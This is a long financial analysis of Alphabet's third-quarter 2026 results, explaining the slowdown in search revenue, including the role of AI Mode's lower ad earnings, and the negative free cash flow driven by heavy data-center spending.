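Two-year growth in search revenue did not slow in the second quarter, but it did in the third. To keep it at 31%, search revenue needed to rise a little over 14% in the third quarter. The harder comparison therefore explains about half of the drop in year-over-year growth from 17% to 12%.

Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, made a similar point on the call. Ehsan quotes her as saying "We left about 3 points of growth versus Q3". "Left" is probably a transcription error for "lapped", which financial executives use when growth is measured against a higher base. Growth had risen by about three points between the second and third quarters of 2025, which fits that reading. Ashkenazi expected the effect to continue in the fourth quarter.

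Analysts seem to have allowed for AI Mode earning less. Ehsan reports that they forecast search revenue of $64.85 billion, which would have been growth of 14.6%. Actual revenue was $1.5 billion lower, and the other reasons have to explain that shortfall.

Exchange rates affect Google's reported growth because it earns much of its advertising revenue in other currencies and reports it in dollars. If a German advertiser spends €100 in both years and the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.15, the reported revenue falls from $120 to $115. Growth can also slow when exchange rates still help, but by less than before. If currency movements add three percentage points to growth in one quarter and one point in the next, growth slows by two points. Schindler's phrase "relative to Q2" could describe either case.

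The Asian retailers were reacting to a change in European customs rules. Until July 2026, parcels worth up to €150 entered the European Union duty-free under a de minimis exemption. Online shops that send cheap goods straight from Asia to European customers relied on it and advertised heavily on Google. When the EU ended the exemption, their sales in Europe became less profitable, and they had less reason to pay for clicks. Their absence also makes the ad auctions less competitive, so other advertisers may pay less for the same ad positions.

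Another explanation for the slowdown is the men's World Cup, which ran from 11 June to 19 July. Schindler said that media and entertainment companies spent more on advertising in the second quarter because of the tournament, and that their spending then settled down. This made the second quarter look unusually strong.

*Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (Forrester, 2026) describes every reason Google gave as temporary except AI Mode, whose use is growing faster than its revenue. The distinction is fair, although the other reasons will fade in different ways. The World Cup is over. The customs rule is permanent, but it will stop reducing growth after a year, when both periods being compared include it. Exchange rates could move in either direction. AI Mode's effect could grow for as long as its share of searches rises faster than its monetization improves.

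Schindler's ranking of the causes also gives a rough limit on AI Mode's effect. Search growth slowed by five percentage points between the second and third quarters, and each point is worth about $570 million of quarterly revenue. If AI Mode mattered less than exchange rates, and every cause reduced growth, AI Mode accounts for less than half of the slowdown, or at most about $1.4 billion. If the harder comparison explains half of the slowdown, the limit falls to about $0.7 billion. But the rapid growth in searches was probably adding to revenue, which could have hidden larger losses from both exchange rates and AI Mode. In that case, AI Mode's true effect could be above either limit.

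## Whether AI Mode replaces ordinary search revenue or adds to it

An AI Mode search that earns less than an ordinary search can still add to Google's revenue, depending on what the person would otherwise have done. If they would have made an ordinary search, Google loses the difference in revenue between the two. If they would have asked a rival chatbot or not searched at all, Google gains whatever the AI Mode search earns.

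### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people make 100 ordinary searches that earn 1 unit each. Google then introduces AI Mode, and people make 20 searches there that earn 0.5 units each.

| AI Mode searches that replace ordinary ones | Ordinary searches left | All searches | Total revenue | Revenue per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the 20 | 100 | 120 | 110 | 0.92 |
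| 10 of the 20 | 90 | 110 | 100 | 0.91 |
| All 20 | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

Google breaks even when half of AI Mode searches are substitutes for ordinary searches, because an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one. More generally, if an AI Mode search earns a fraction *m* of what an ordinary search earns, total revenue falls only when the share of substitutes is greater than *m*. For example, if an AI Mode search earned 20% as much, revenue would fall only if more than one in five were substitutes.

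Revenue per search falls by 8% to 10% in every row, but total revenue rises by 10% in the first row and falls by 10% in the last. An investor who knows only that AI Mode earns less per search cannot tell which row describes Google.

The break-even point also depends on which searches move to AI Mode. Many ordinary searches earn nothing. If the 20 replaced searches had earned 0.3 units each, Google would lose 6 units and gain 10, so revenue would rise to 104 even with complete substitution. If they had been shopping searches worth 2 units each, revenue would fall to 70. Schindler's remark that many AI Mode queries come from people at an early stage of research suggests that searches that earn less are moving first.

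The total also depends on follow-up questions. If the 20 AI Mode searches are five conversations of four questions each, and each conversation replaces one ordinary search, Google keeps 95 units from ordinary search and earns 10 from AI Mode, for a total of 105.

### How much searching has moved

AI Mode handles a much smaller share of searches than in the example, though estimates differ widely. *The SERP Stops Being the Default Between 2028 and 2030* (Forrester, 2026) cites an estimate by the web-traffic firm Similarweb that AI Mode accounted for 0.34% of Google searches from January to April 2026.

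That looks too low beside Google's own figures. In October 2025 Pichai said that more than 75 million people used AI Mode every day. Earlier that year Google had said it handled over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. Even one AI Mode query per user would have been about 0.5% of that, months before the period Similarweb measured. Mohan (2026), a Google vice president, wrote in a May post, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S*, that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Similarweb's panel may miss much of the use on phones.

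If queries kept doubling every quarter, AI Mode's share in the third quarter of 2026 was a little over 1% on Similarweb's data and at least 4% on Google's. If every one of those queries replaced an average search and earned half as much, AI Mode would have reduced Google's search revenue by about 0.6% to 2%, or $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion for the quarter. The reduction could be larger, because the higher figure assumes that each user made only one query a day in 2025. But it is also pessimistic to assume that every AI Mode query replaced an ordinary search.

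### The case that the gap is temporary

Google usually introduces a new search format with few or no ads. AI Overviews ran for about five months in the United States before Google put ads in them. Search Engine Journal reported that Google was still testing ads in AI Mode when Google published its fourth-quarter results in February 2026. In most other countries, AI Mode had no ads for about a year. So some of the gap comes from Google's choice to delay ads.

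Google is now adding those ads in more countries and in more parts of a conversation. This expansion is also well documented, but an extra ad raises revenue only if people click on it and it doesn't take clicks from another ad.

Optimists also expect the extra detail in longer questions to attract advertisers. Someone who asks for shoes for a heavy runner with sore knees, under $150 and in stock nearby, has given a shop several reasons to bid. The public evidence for this comes from Google. Schindler said that people click on sponsored product listings in AI Mode at rates comparable to those for unpaid listings, according to *Google розширює пошукову рекламу зі штучним інтелектом по всьому світу* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the October call. That is encouraging for the format, but it doesn't compare ads in AI Mode with ads in ordinary search. If people rarely click on anything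 in AI Mode, both rates could be very low.

Even if all of this is right, the loss from substitution could grow before it shrinks, because it depends on AI Mode's share of searches multiplied by the gap in earnings. If the share doubles from 4% to 8%, the gap has to halve, say from 50% to 25%, to keep the loss at the same percentage of revenue. With AI Mode queries doubling every quarter, Google would have to halve the gap every quarter too.

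### Mobile search and YouTube Shorts

Google has twice before moved users to a format that earned less. One was search on phones, which people began to use in the early 2010s. Phone screens held fewer ads, many shops' websites worked badly on them, and advertisers paid less per click. In the third quarter of 2012, Google's average cost per click fell 15% from a year earlier, and its shares fell 8% on the day of the results.

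However, paid clicks rose 33% in the same quarter, which more than made up for the lower price. Revenue from Google's own websites, most of it from search, doubled from about $26 billion in 2011 to $52 billion in 2015. The average cost per click kept falling over that period, partly because it included cheap ads on YouTube. The mobile precedent therefore shows that total revenue can grow strongly while each click earns less, but not that the gap in earnings closes.

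Phones also gave people new occasions to search, such as at a bus stop or in a shop. AI Mode runs on the same devices and starts from the same search box, so its queries seem more likely to replace ordinary searches.

YouTube Shorts, a feed of short vertical videos that YouTube brought to the United States in March 2021, is a closer match. Time spent on Shorts can replace time spent on longer videos, which carried more ads. In April 2022 Alphabet told investors that the growth of Shorts was slightly slowing YouTube's revenue growth. YouTube's advertising revenue fell 2% in the third quarter of that year, when the whole advertising market was weak. In October 2025 Pichai said in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that Shorts in the United States now earned more per hour watched than traditional YouTube videos.

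That took about four and a half years from the US launch. On the same timetable, AI Mode would catch up with ordinary search around the end of 2029.

AI Mode may not follow the same course as Shorts. An ad between two short videos does not compete with them, because a viewer who finishes one still wants the next. But an AI answer can give people what they would have clicked on an ad to find. Google and its supporters would also naturally choose mobile search and Shorts as examples because both succeeded. Smart speakers, which answer questions aloud, never became a large advertising business.

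### The case that the gap will last

Direct answers give people less reason to visit another website. Similarweb found that between 1.6% and 2.5% of AI Mode queries led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 17% to 19% of traditional searches, according to Forrester. Follow-up questions explain only part of this gap. If an average conversation had four queries, roughly 6% to 10% of conversations would lead to a visit, still far below the rate for traditional search. But these figures cover all kinds of visits, and people who want to buy something may click much more often than people who want a fact.

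Many questions also have no commercial value in any format. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, gives examples of the new types of questions that AI Overviews encourage, including how much sleep an adult needs and how a flat white differs from a cappuccino. Few advertisers would pay much to appear beside the answers. This could keep AI Mode's average earnings low permanently, but it is not a reason to expect lower total revenue, because people either would not have asked these questions before or would have asked them in ordinary search, where they also earned Google little.

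Competition may limit how many ads Google can show. People who find AI Mode cluttered can instead use ChatGPT, which had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, or Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026, while Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay ad-free. If rival chatbots carry more ads, Google can add more without driving people away. *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*, from the research firm Forrester, argues that subscriptions and business licenses cannot pay for AI search on Google's scale, so advertisers will have to. If the same is true of Google's rivals, ad-free chatbots will remain a small part of the market or become expensive.

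So far people seem to be using chatbots in addition to Google. Similarweb found that most ChatGPT users kept using Google too. In *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, the journalist John Battelle (2026) calls AI Mode the world's largest consumer AI application because more than a billion people use it. But Google's figure is monthly and OpenAI's figure of 900 million is weekly, so they do not show that AI Mode is ahead.

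AI Mode may also keep revenue that Google would otherwise lose to chatbots. Suppose that, without AI Mode, the 20 searches in the example would have gone to ChatGPT. Google's revenue would have fallen from 100 to 80. With AI Mode, which earns half as much per search, it falls to 90. AI Mode would therefore have saved Google 10 units, even though the accounts would show revenue down by 10.

### A cause that grows

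Duane Forrester, a search-marketing consultant, makes the best-known argument that AI Mode is a lasting problem. Forrester (2026) argues in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* that AI Mode's effect grows every quarter because Google is promoting it, while the other causes of the slowdown fade. Forrester discloses that he owns a company that measures visibility in AI answers.

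Exchange rates added about one percentage point to Alphabet's total revenue growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. Forrester therefore also attributes one or two points of the five-point slowdown in search growth to currency. Schindler called currency the largest cause, so if Forrester is right, AI Mode accounts for less than that. Its effect may be lasting but still quite small.

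Google replies that AI Mode's earnings will improve, and Forrester allows for this, expecting the gap to widen only "until ad yield inside the answer catches up". His argument that every query AI Mode adds brings lower monetization also needs a qualification, because an AI Mode query reduces revenue only if it replaces an ordinary search.

Even if AI Mode always earned less per search than ordinary search, it would slow growth only while its share of searches was rising. Suppose that share went from nothing to 40% over four years, and that AI Mode earned half as much per search and only replaced ordinary searches. Search revenue would end up 20% lower than it would otherwise have been, reducing growth by a little over five points in each of those years. After that, AI Mode's share would stop rising and growth would return to normal, from a lower level. Forrester's distinction between AI Mode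 and the other causes is therefore most useful for the next few years. Those years matter a great deal to investors, because a company that permanently loses a fifth of its search revenue is worth less even if growth recovers.

### What Google said about added searches

Google has argued since 2025 that its AI features make people search more. According to MediaPost's *Google Hits Back At Pew Report*, Google said at its second-quarter results that July that AI Overviews were driving over 10% more queries. Google's fuller wording, on Think with Google, limits that growth to "the types of queries that show AI Overviews" in its biggest markets, such as the United States and India. In the Pew study, 18% of US searches produced an AI summary. If the 10% applied only to searches like those, total searches would rise by about 2%.

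Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* also reported that total clicks on unpaid links were "relatively stable" from one year to the next. If people were searching more, they were clicking on these links less often per search, which matters more to website owners than to Google.

Google extended the claim to AI Mode in October 2025, when Pichai said it was "already driving incremental total query growth for Search". Schindler said on the same call that commercial queries were growing too, "creating more opportunities for monetization". Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* interpreted these remarks as an argument that AI features were expanding search rather than cannibalizing it, and noted that Google gave no figures for how often people clicked through to websites.

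Revenue growth kept accelerating until early 2026 while AI Mode's use multiplied, which seemed to support Google's account. But AI Mode was then such a small part of search that growth could have kept accelerating even if all AI Mode use had replaced ordinary searches.

In April 2026 Pichai said queries were at an all-time high, and in May Mohan called AI features the leading reason. In July Pichai said AI Mode was bringing "an incremental increase in Search queries overall". He also said search use had reached a record during the World Cup, so AI was not the only cause of the growth. In October he reported the fastest growth in queries for five years, but Schindler said on the same call that AI Mode's lower monetization had held revenue back.

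These statements do not contradict each other. Google had claimed that AI Mode increased the total number of searches, but never that it replaced no ordinary ones. The total can rise while revenue stays the same, as in the middle row of the table, where searches rise 10% and half of the AI Mode searches are substitutes.

But Schindler's answer weakens the impression that more searches would bring more revenue. An analyst had asked why revenue was not growing as fast as the number of searches. If AI Mode queries are additional and earn less than ordinary searches, they could explain the difference without replacing any of them. However, Schindler also listed AI Mode among the reasons revenue grew more slowly than in the second quarter. Additional queries that earn something cannot reduce revenue, so this part of his answer can be read as conceding that AI Mode had replaced some ordinary searches,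 or at least that it was adding less new revenue than before.

Google's query counts cannot show whether AI Mode replaces ordinary search revenue or adds to it, partly because nobody outside the company knows what it counts as a query. Gadget Hacks points out that Google did not specify in its remarks whether each follow-up question in AI Mode is a separate query. Google has said that a significant portion of AI Mode queries lead to follow-ups. If each follow-up counts, a person who replaces one ordinary search with a four-question conversation adds three queries to Google's total. Google could report that as growth even though the person was looking for only one thing and used a format that may earn Google less.

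Google could measure substitution directly by withholding AI Mode from a random group of users and comparing their searches and the revenue they generate with those of other users. It has probably done this, since it tests its products constantly and has described the added queries as "incremental", but it has published no such results.

### What Google has done since the results

Google announced the wider rollout of AI Mode ads on the evening of its results, before the share price fell in regular trading, so it must have planned the change beforehand. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the ten new countries as Australia, Canada, India, Kenya, Malaysia, New Zealand, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and Singapore. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow before the end of the year. Google also introduced its multi-turn ads in the United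 States. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google promised clear labels to separate ads from its other recommendations.

The expansion of ads in AI Mode covers only English, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode To 10+ Countries, Adds Multiturn Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). That limits how much it can earn at first. Canada and Australia are rich markets where most people search in English, but many people in India and Pakistan search in other languages, and an English-only format would reach very few people in Brazil and Mexico. The expansion also leaves out Germany, France and Japan, all large advertising markets.

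Rijo (2026) reported in *Advertisers in 10 more countries can't opt out of Google's AI Mode* that existing campaigns for search ads, product listings and Performance Max, Google's automated ad-buying tool, now enter AI Mode automatically and that advertisers cannot opt out. This gives AI Mode's auctions many bidders from the first day, which should support the price of a click. It could also somewhat reduce ordinary search revenue, because advertisers who find that AI Mode clicks rarely lead to sales cannot exclude them and may lower their bids for the whole campaign.

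*Paid Search Is Moving Up The Funnel* (Jarboe, 2026) recommends that advertisers protect their budgets as AI Mode brings in more early-stage questions, and that they test whether ads beside such questions pay for themselves. The results will decide much of the argument about longer questions, because a detailed question is worth more to Google only if advertisers will pay more to appear beside the answer.

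Google has continued to add ad formats to AI Mode. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 12 November that AI Mode was showing ads for local shops, with four sponsored placements in a single answer. Google usually shows no more than four text ads above the links on an ordinary results page, so an AI Mode answer can evidently hold a similar number. This was only one answer to a shopping question, so it does not show how many ads AI Mode carries on average.

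There is much less evidence for a report that Google might be retreating from AI Mode. On 30 October a user named Len Raleigh posted a screenshot of a Google search bar without its AI Mode button. Raleigh described it as a test and still had AI Mode on other machines. Schwartz's trade site, Search Engine Roundtable, covered the post on 3 November, but Schwartz could not reproduce the change. Rijo found that later articles left out the uncertainty and that one linked the missing button to the fall in Alphabet's shares. None of the articles included a comment from Google. Nobody else had reported seeing the change, and Google has moved the entry points to AI Mode many times before.

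If the test was real, it might have been a small version of the experiment described above. Schwartz suggested that Google runs such tests on a few users to compare those users with everyone else. People could still reach AI Mode from an AI Overview when the button was hidden, so the comparison would probably understate substitution.

Nick Fox, Google's senior vice president responsible for search, said on 7 December that the company was still putting adoption of its AI features ahead of immediate monetization, according to EconoTimes' *Google Executive Says Search Query Growth Hit Five-Year High in Q3* (2026). Google was also piloting "discovery ads", aimed at people in the early stages of a search. If Fox's description is accurate, Google expects use of AI Mode to keep growing before earnings from it catch up, and is willing to lose some revenue in the meantime.

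## Capital spending, cash flow and profit

Investors' second worry was Alphabet's spending on data centers, chips and other equipment. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculated that this spending exceeded the operating profit of Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, by about $12.2 billion in the third quarter. Google can put the use of AI Mode ahead of its earnings only while the company can pay for everything else it is building.

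### How free cash flow turned negative

Alphabet's operations generated $42.29 billion of cash in the quarter and its capital spending was $51.36 billion, which left free cash flow of minus $9.07 billion. The reported forecast for free cash flow was about minus $2.7 billion.

The table shows how profit turned into free cash flow in the two years. The figures come from Rijo, except for "other items", which is the remainder.

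| Billions of dollars | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Depreciation | +5.6 | +8.4 |
| Share-based pay | +6.4 | +8.6 |
| Gains (−) or losses (+) on shareholdings | −10.9 | +9.0 |
| Changes in working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 |
| Other items | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| **Cash from operations** | **48.4** | **42.3** |
| Capital spending | −24.0 | −51.4 |
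| **Free cash flow** | **24.5** | **−9.1** |

Depreciation allows a company to report rising profits while its cash runs down. If Alphabet buys a server for $60,000 and expects it to last six years, it pays the full price at once, but its profit falls by only $10,000 a year. Depreciation in the third quarter was about a sixth of capital spending, so Alphabet has yet to deduct most of the cost of its new data centers from its profits. S&P Global (2026) reported that about 60% of the year's capital spending would go on servers. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 and its servers last six years, depreciation on that year's servers alone will be $20 billion a year, or about an eighth of its current operating income.

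Higher capital spending accounted for $27.4 billion of the $33.5 billion fall in free cash flow. The rest came from operations, which generated 13% less cash than a year earlier even though operating income rose. The main cause was an increase in working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold goods and unpaid customer bills. Customers owed Alphabet $3.9 billion more by the end of the quarter, for example, and its inventory grew by $3.2 billion.

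That inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet did not explain the increase in its earnings release, but Google has begun selling complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, for use in customers' own data centers. Unsold systems and parts would count as inventory. If they make up most of the increase, some of the cash should come back when Google delivers them.

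Alphabet also paid $5.2 billion during the quarter for a 2018 fine, according to its quarterly filing, as Rijo reported. The European Commission had fined Google for using its Android phone software to strengthen its search engine, and Google fought the decision in court for years. Alphabet had deducted the cost from its profit in 2018, so the payment reduced cash in 2026 but not profit.

If Alphabet paid the whole fine in the third quarter, free cash flow without it would have been about minus $3.9 billion, only $1.2 billion worse than the forecast. It is unclear how many analysts had included the fine in their forecasts. For those who had, the shortfall in the underlying business would have been much larger.

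### Spending plans and commitments

Alphabet's capital spending was $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect $175–185 billion for 2026, when analysts were forecasting $119.5 billion, according to *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears*. It later raised the range to $180–190 billion, then to $195–205 billion in July.

In October, Alphabet kept its July forecast range for 2026 capital spending. It had spent $132 billion by the end of September, so it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan, at least 23% more than in the third quarter. If cash from operations only matches the fourth quarter of 2025, when it was about $52 billion, free cash flow will be between minus $11 billion and minus $21 billion.

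Few people expected Alphabet's free cash flow to fall this far at the start of the year. iTiger's *Why Alphabet's stock is falling despite booming cloud growth* quoted a February warning from Barton Crockett of the brokerage Rosenblatt, one of the few analysts who did not recommend buying the shares. Crockett thought free cash flow could fall by more than 90% in 2026, to about $5 billion. Free cash flow for the first three quarters was minus $4.8 billion.

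Ashkenazi also repeated her July statement that spending would rise significantly in 2027. EconoTimes reported that Alphabet would give details with its fourth-quarter results. Until then, investors have to guess the size of the increase. "Significantly" could describe a 25% rise, to about $250 billion, or a 50% rise, to about $300 billion.

Alphabet has also signed contracts that commit it to spending for years. Rijo put the total at $1.08 trillion, about two years of revenue at the current rate. Most of it is $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Another $130.5 billion is for data center and energy supply leases that have not yet begun. Some payments are due after 2031. Only part of the money will count as capital spending, because contracts for electricity and video rights are running costs.

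Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations on data centers and power equipment, which it must pay if the data centers' tenants cannot. It may never have to pay anything, but it is most likely to if demand for AI computing falls, when its own data centers would also be earning less.

### Borrowing, new shares and interest rates

Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in the third quarter, far more than it needed to cover the shortfall. It borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. It bought back no shares, although it had been buying them back a year earlier.

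In June Alphabet had announced plans to sell about $85 billion of shares, which appear to include the $40 billion program of gradual sales. The dilution is small, since $85 billion was about 2% of the company at the price just before the October fall. Raising money from investors to build data centers was still a major change, because for years Alphabet had used spare cash to reduce the number of its shares, which gave each remaining share a larger claim on its profits.

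Investors were already nervous about the cost of borrowing, according to AP's report on the day's trading. One way higher interest rates affect a company like Alphabet is by making its debt more expensive. An extra percentage point of interest on $28.7 billion of notes would add $287 million a year, which is less than Alphabet's operating income for one day.

The second effect is much larger. Investors value a share by estimating the company's future cash and reducing each year's amount to what it is worth today, because money they have now could earn interest. At 4% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth $67.60 today. At 5% it is worth $61.40, or 9% less. For $100 due next year, the same increase in rates lowers the value by only 1%. Alphabet is spending cash now for cash it hopes to receive much later, so high rates reduce the value of that later cash without reducing current spending.

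Interest rates did not jump overnight on 28 October, so they cannot explain the fall by themselves, but they made investors less patient with any sign that the returns would be smaller or arrive later.

### The loss on shareholdings

Earnings per share were probably the least important figure in the results, though the most alarming. They were $2.12, far below the forecast of about $3.01, largely because of the loss on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Accounting rules require Alphabet to count most changes in the value of these stakes in its profit, even if it sells nothing. In the third quarter of 2025 the stakes gained $10.73 billion, according to Xinhua. A year later they lost $8.66 billion. The difference of $19.4 billion was about twice the increase in operating income.

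The Hebrew-language report *הכנסות גוגל זינקו ב-25%, אבל המניה צנחה ב-10%* (מנדזיצקי, 2026) attributed the loss to SpaceX, which Alphabet has partly owned since 2015.

Investors usually set such items aside. A fall in SpaceX's share price is unrelated to Google's advertising business, takes no cash out of Alphabet and may reverse next quarter. When the stake is in a listed company, investors can also follow its share price daily instead of waiting for Alphabet's accounts. Even counted in full, $8.66 billion was only about 0.2% of Alphabet's market value.

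But the shareholdings do not explain the whole miss. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reported that the loss reduced earnings per share by $0.55 after tax. Without the loss, earnings per share would have been $2.67, still $0.34, or 11%, below the forecast. FN2's *Alphabet Inc. earnings overview* puts the miss at 11.3%, which suggests that FN2 made the same adjustment.

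That remaining $0.34 a share is worth about $4.2 billion. Weak advertising is one likely cause, since Google's advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below the average forecast reported by Reuters. Alphabet also recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two new European fines. According to S&P Global, the company had warned in July that renting expensive computing capacity from other companies until its own was ready would put pressure on third-quarter profit margins. Some analysts may also have included gains on shareholdings in their forecasts, in which case part of the $0.34 reflects those gains rather than the performance of the business.

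The 30% rise in operating income overstates the underlying growth, because a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine over advertising technology had made operating income unusually low in the third quarter of 2025. Excluding fines in both years, operating income grew about 20%, while revenue grew 25%. Alphabet was still very profitable, but its costs grew slightly faster than its revenue, and its profit margin on this basis slipped from about 34% to a little under 33%, consistent with the July warning.

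### The July fall

Alphabet's shares had already fallen sharply over spending while search was doing well. On 22 July 2026 the company reported that second-quarter revenue had grown 24%, search revenue 17% and Google Cloud revenue 82%. It also reported capital spending of $45 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and negative free cash flow for the first time since it went public. On the call, Ashkenazi raised the full-year spending forecast by $15 billion. An article on Webull quotes her explanation, "an acceleration in the delivery of capacity to meet growing demand". In other words, suppliers were delivering equipment sooner than planned.

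The new range was well above the $187.8 billion that analysts had expected. The next day the shares closed at $317.69, down 7.13%, according to *Stock Market Today, July 23*. Published estimates of the loss in market value run from $275 billion to $294 billion, and a calculation using Alphabet's full share count gives about $298 billion.

AI Mode probably did not cause that fall. Search revenue was growing quickly, Pichai had said that AI Mode was adding searches, and Schindler's statement that it earned less came three months later. Fortune (2026) described the negative cash flow as "eye opening" to investors, given how much money Alphabet's businesses bring in. It also quoted Brad Warden, a portfolio manager at Nomura Asset Management whose fund held Alphabet, as saying that the large technology companies looked cheap but were "guilty until proven innocent" because AI might disrupt their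 businesses.

Alphabet's spending plans explain only part of its 7% fall. The seven largest technology stocks lost $787 billion that day, and *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) also mentioned Tesla's results and uncertainty about war with Iran. Webull reported that Microsoft fell 2.2% and Meta 3.4%. If Alphabet would have fallen by about as much without any news of its own, its results account for four or five percentage points. This comparison is imperfect, because Alphabet's spending plans could have frightened investors in its rivals too. There were also doubts about the quality of Alphabet's AI. *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pichai conceded Google needed to improve at coding but rejected claims that it was losing the AI race.

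Investors reacted similarly, but less strongly, in February, when Alphabet announced its first spending forecast for 2026. Its shares dropped more than 6% in late trading (Fortune, 2026), but by early the next day they were down only a little over 3%.

The July fall shows that spending can reduce Alphabet's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars without any bad news from search. That does not mean spending caused the October fall. By then investors knew about the $195–205 billion plan and had already marked the shares down for it. The plan implied average spending of $57 billion to $62 billion in each of the third and fourth quarters, so the $51.4 billion that Alphabet spent in the third was, if anything, on the low side. The unpleasant surprise was that less cash came in than investors expected.

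Slower search growth could also have changed how investors saw a spending plan they already knew about. A company whose main business grows 17% a year can expect to catch up with heavy spending sooner than one whose main business grows 12%. If investors did see the plan differently for this reason, the effects of search and spending partly overlap, and adding them separately would count some of the loss twice.

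### Microsoft on the same evening

Microsoft, which was also spending heavily on AI, reported on 28 October as well. Its capital spending was $45.2 billion, about $6 billion less than Alphabet's, but it had positive free cash flow of $18.6 billion and its shares barely moved.

Microsoft's two figures add up to about $64 billion of cash from operations, compared with Alphabet's $42 billion. Microsoft's true figure may be lower, because it usually counts some leased equipment as capital spending. Most of the gap between the companies' free cash flows therefore came from the difference in cash generated by their businesses. This is some evidence that investors will accept spending on this scale if a company can pay for it out of its own earnings.

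But Microsoft also differs from Alphabet in having a small search business and making most of its money from software and cloud services. EconoTimes reported that revenue at Azure, its main cloud business, grew 48%. According to Fortune, Microsoft's shares traded at 19 times expected annual profits in July, below their average of 27 over the previous decade, so investors may already have allowed for disappointment. Worries about spending had also contributed to a 10% fall in Microsoft's shares in January. The comparison makes it hard to argue that the market simply turned against AI spending on 29 October, but it doesn't show how much of Alphabet's fall came from its cash problem and how much from its search problem, because Microsoft had neither.

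### The case for the spending

Customers are already paying to use Alphabet's data centers, which is the best argument for them. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating income tripled to $11.12 billion. Its operating margin rose from 24% to 36%. Cloud produced about 80% of the increase in Alphabet's operating income and more than 60% of the increase in its revenue.

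Google might have grown faster with more equipment. Pichai said in February that he expected the company to be short of computing capacity all year, and in July that it was still "supply constrained". If Google is turning away business, a new data center should start earning revenue soon after it opens, and delaying construction to save cash would also delay that revenue.

Customers have also committed to future spending. Cloud's backlog, the revenue it expects from contracts already signed, grew from $514 billion in July to $567.7 billion in October, more than four and a half years of revenue at the current rate. A rough calculation also supports the investment. Alphabet's capital spending over the past four quarters was about $160 billion, and Cloud's operating income is running about $30 billion a year higher than it was a year ago. That would be an annual return of 19% after depreciation.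 The estimate understates the return because many of the new buildings are not yet in use and some serve search or YouTube, but it also leaves out most of the depreciation, which is still to come.

Sales of TPU systems make the growth harder to judge because each sale brings in a large sum once, while renting out chips brings in money every month. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said there were more than 100 significant TPU customers and that growth without the system sales was "very, very strong". He gave no figure for that growth in those remarks. Rented computing provided the vast majority of the revenue, so Cloud would have grown fast without the system sales, but perhaps not by 103%.

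The backlog has a similar weakness. Rijo noted that it includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, an AI infrastructure company in which Google owns a minority stake. If Google signed that contract during the quarter, it accounts for almost a third of the quarter's backlog growth. Google also sells computing power to AI laboratories, some of which depend on raising money from investors to pay their bills. Their contracts are worth less if investors stop funding AI.

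Alphabet's purchase commitments are almost twice as large as the backlog, so Cloud customers have not promised enough to cover them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the commitments also support search, YouTube and the Gemini app, which earn money without long contracts. Alphabet is relying on new Cloud contracts and on advertising, mostly from search, to cover the difference.

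## How analysts and investors explained the fall

Analysts and investors disagreed about which part of the results had caused the fall. Some thought AI had begun to harm Google's search business, and others thought Alphabet was spending money faster than it could earn it back. A third group believed the market had overreacted to a problem Google would soon fix. Many of these people work for banks or funds with an interest in Alphabet's shares.

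### AI as a threat to search

Mike O'Rourke, chief market strategist at the brokerage JonesTrading, told The Wall Street Journal that Google "showed vulnerability to AI", as Mones reported. Jeffrey Wlodarczak, chief executive of Pivotal Research, expected bears (people who think a share will fall) to call this the first quarter in which AI had begun to "seriously hurt" search (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Alphabet just had its worst day as a public company*).

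This fear dates from ChatGPT's release. Steady search growth in 2025 eased it for a time, according to Sizov's Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, attributed the growth partly to people making more queries, because conversations with a chatbot continue from one question to the next.

As long as revenue rose with queries, investors could treat heavy use of AI Mode as good news. According to the Bloomberg article, the mood on Wall Street worsened near the end of the October earnings call, when Schindler said AI Mode's lower monetization had held revenue back.

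Some people quoted in support of this explanation were predicting what others would say. Wlodarczak was describing the bears' argument. Justin Post and Nitin Bansal, who cover Alphabet for Bank of America, wrote that "Search AI transition will fuel the bears", but still recommended buying the shares.

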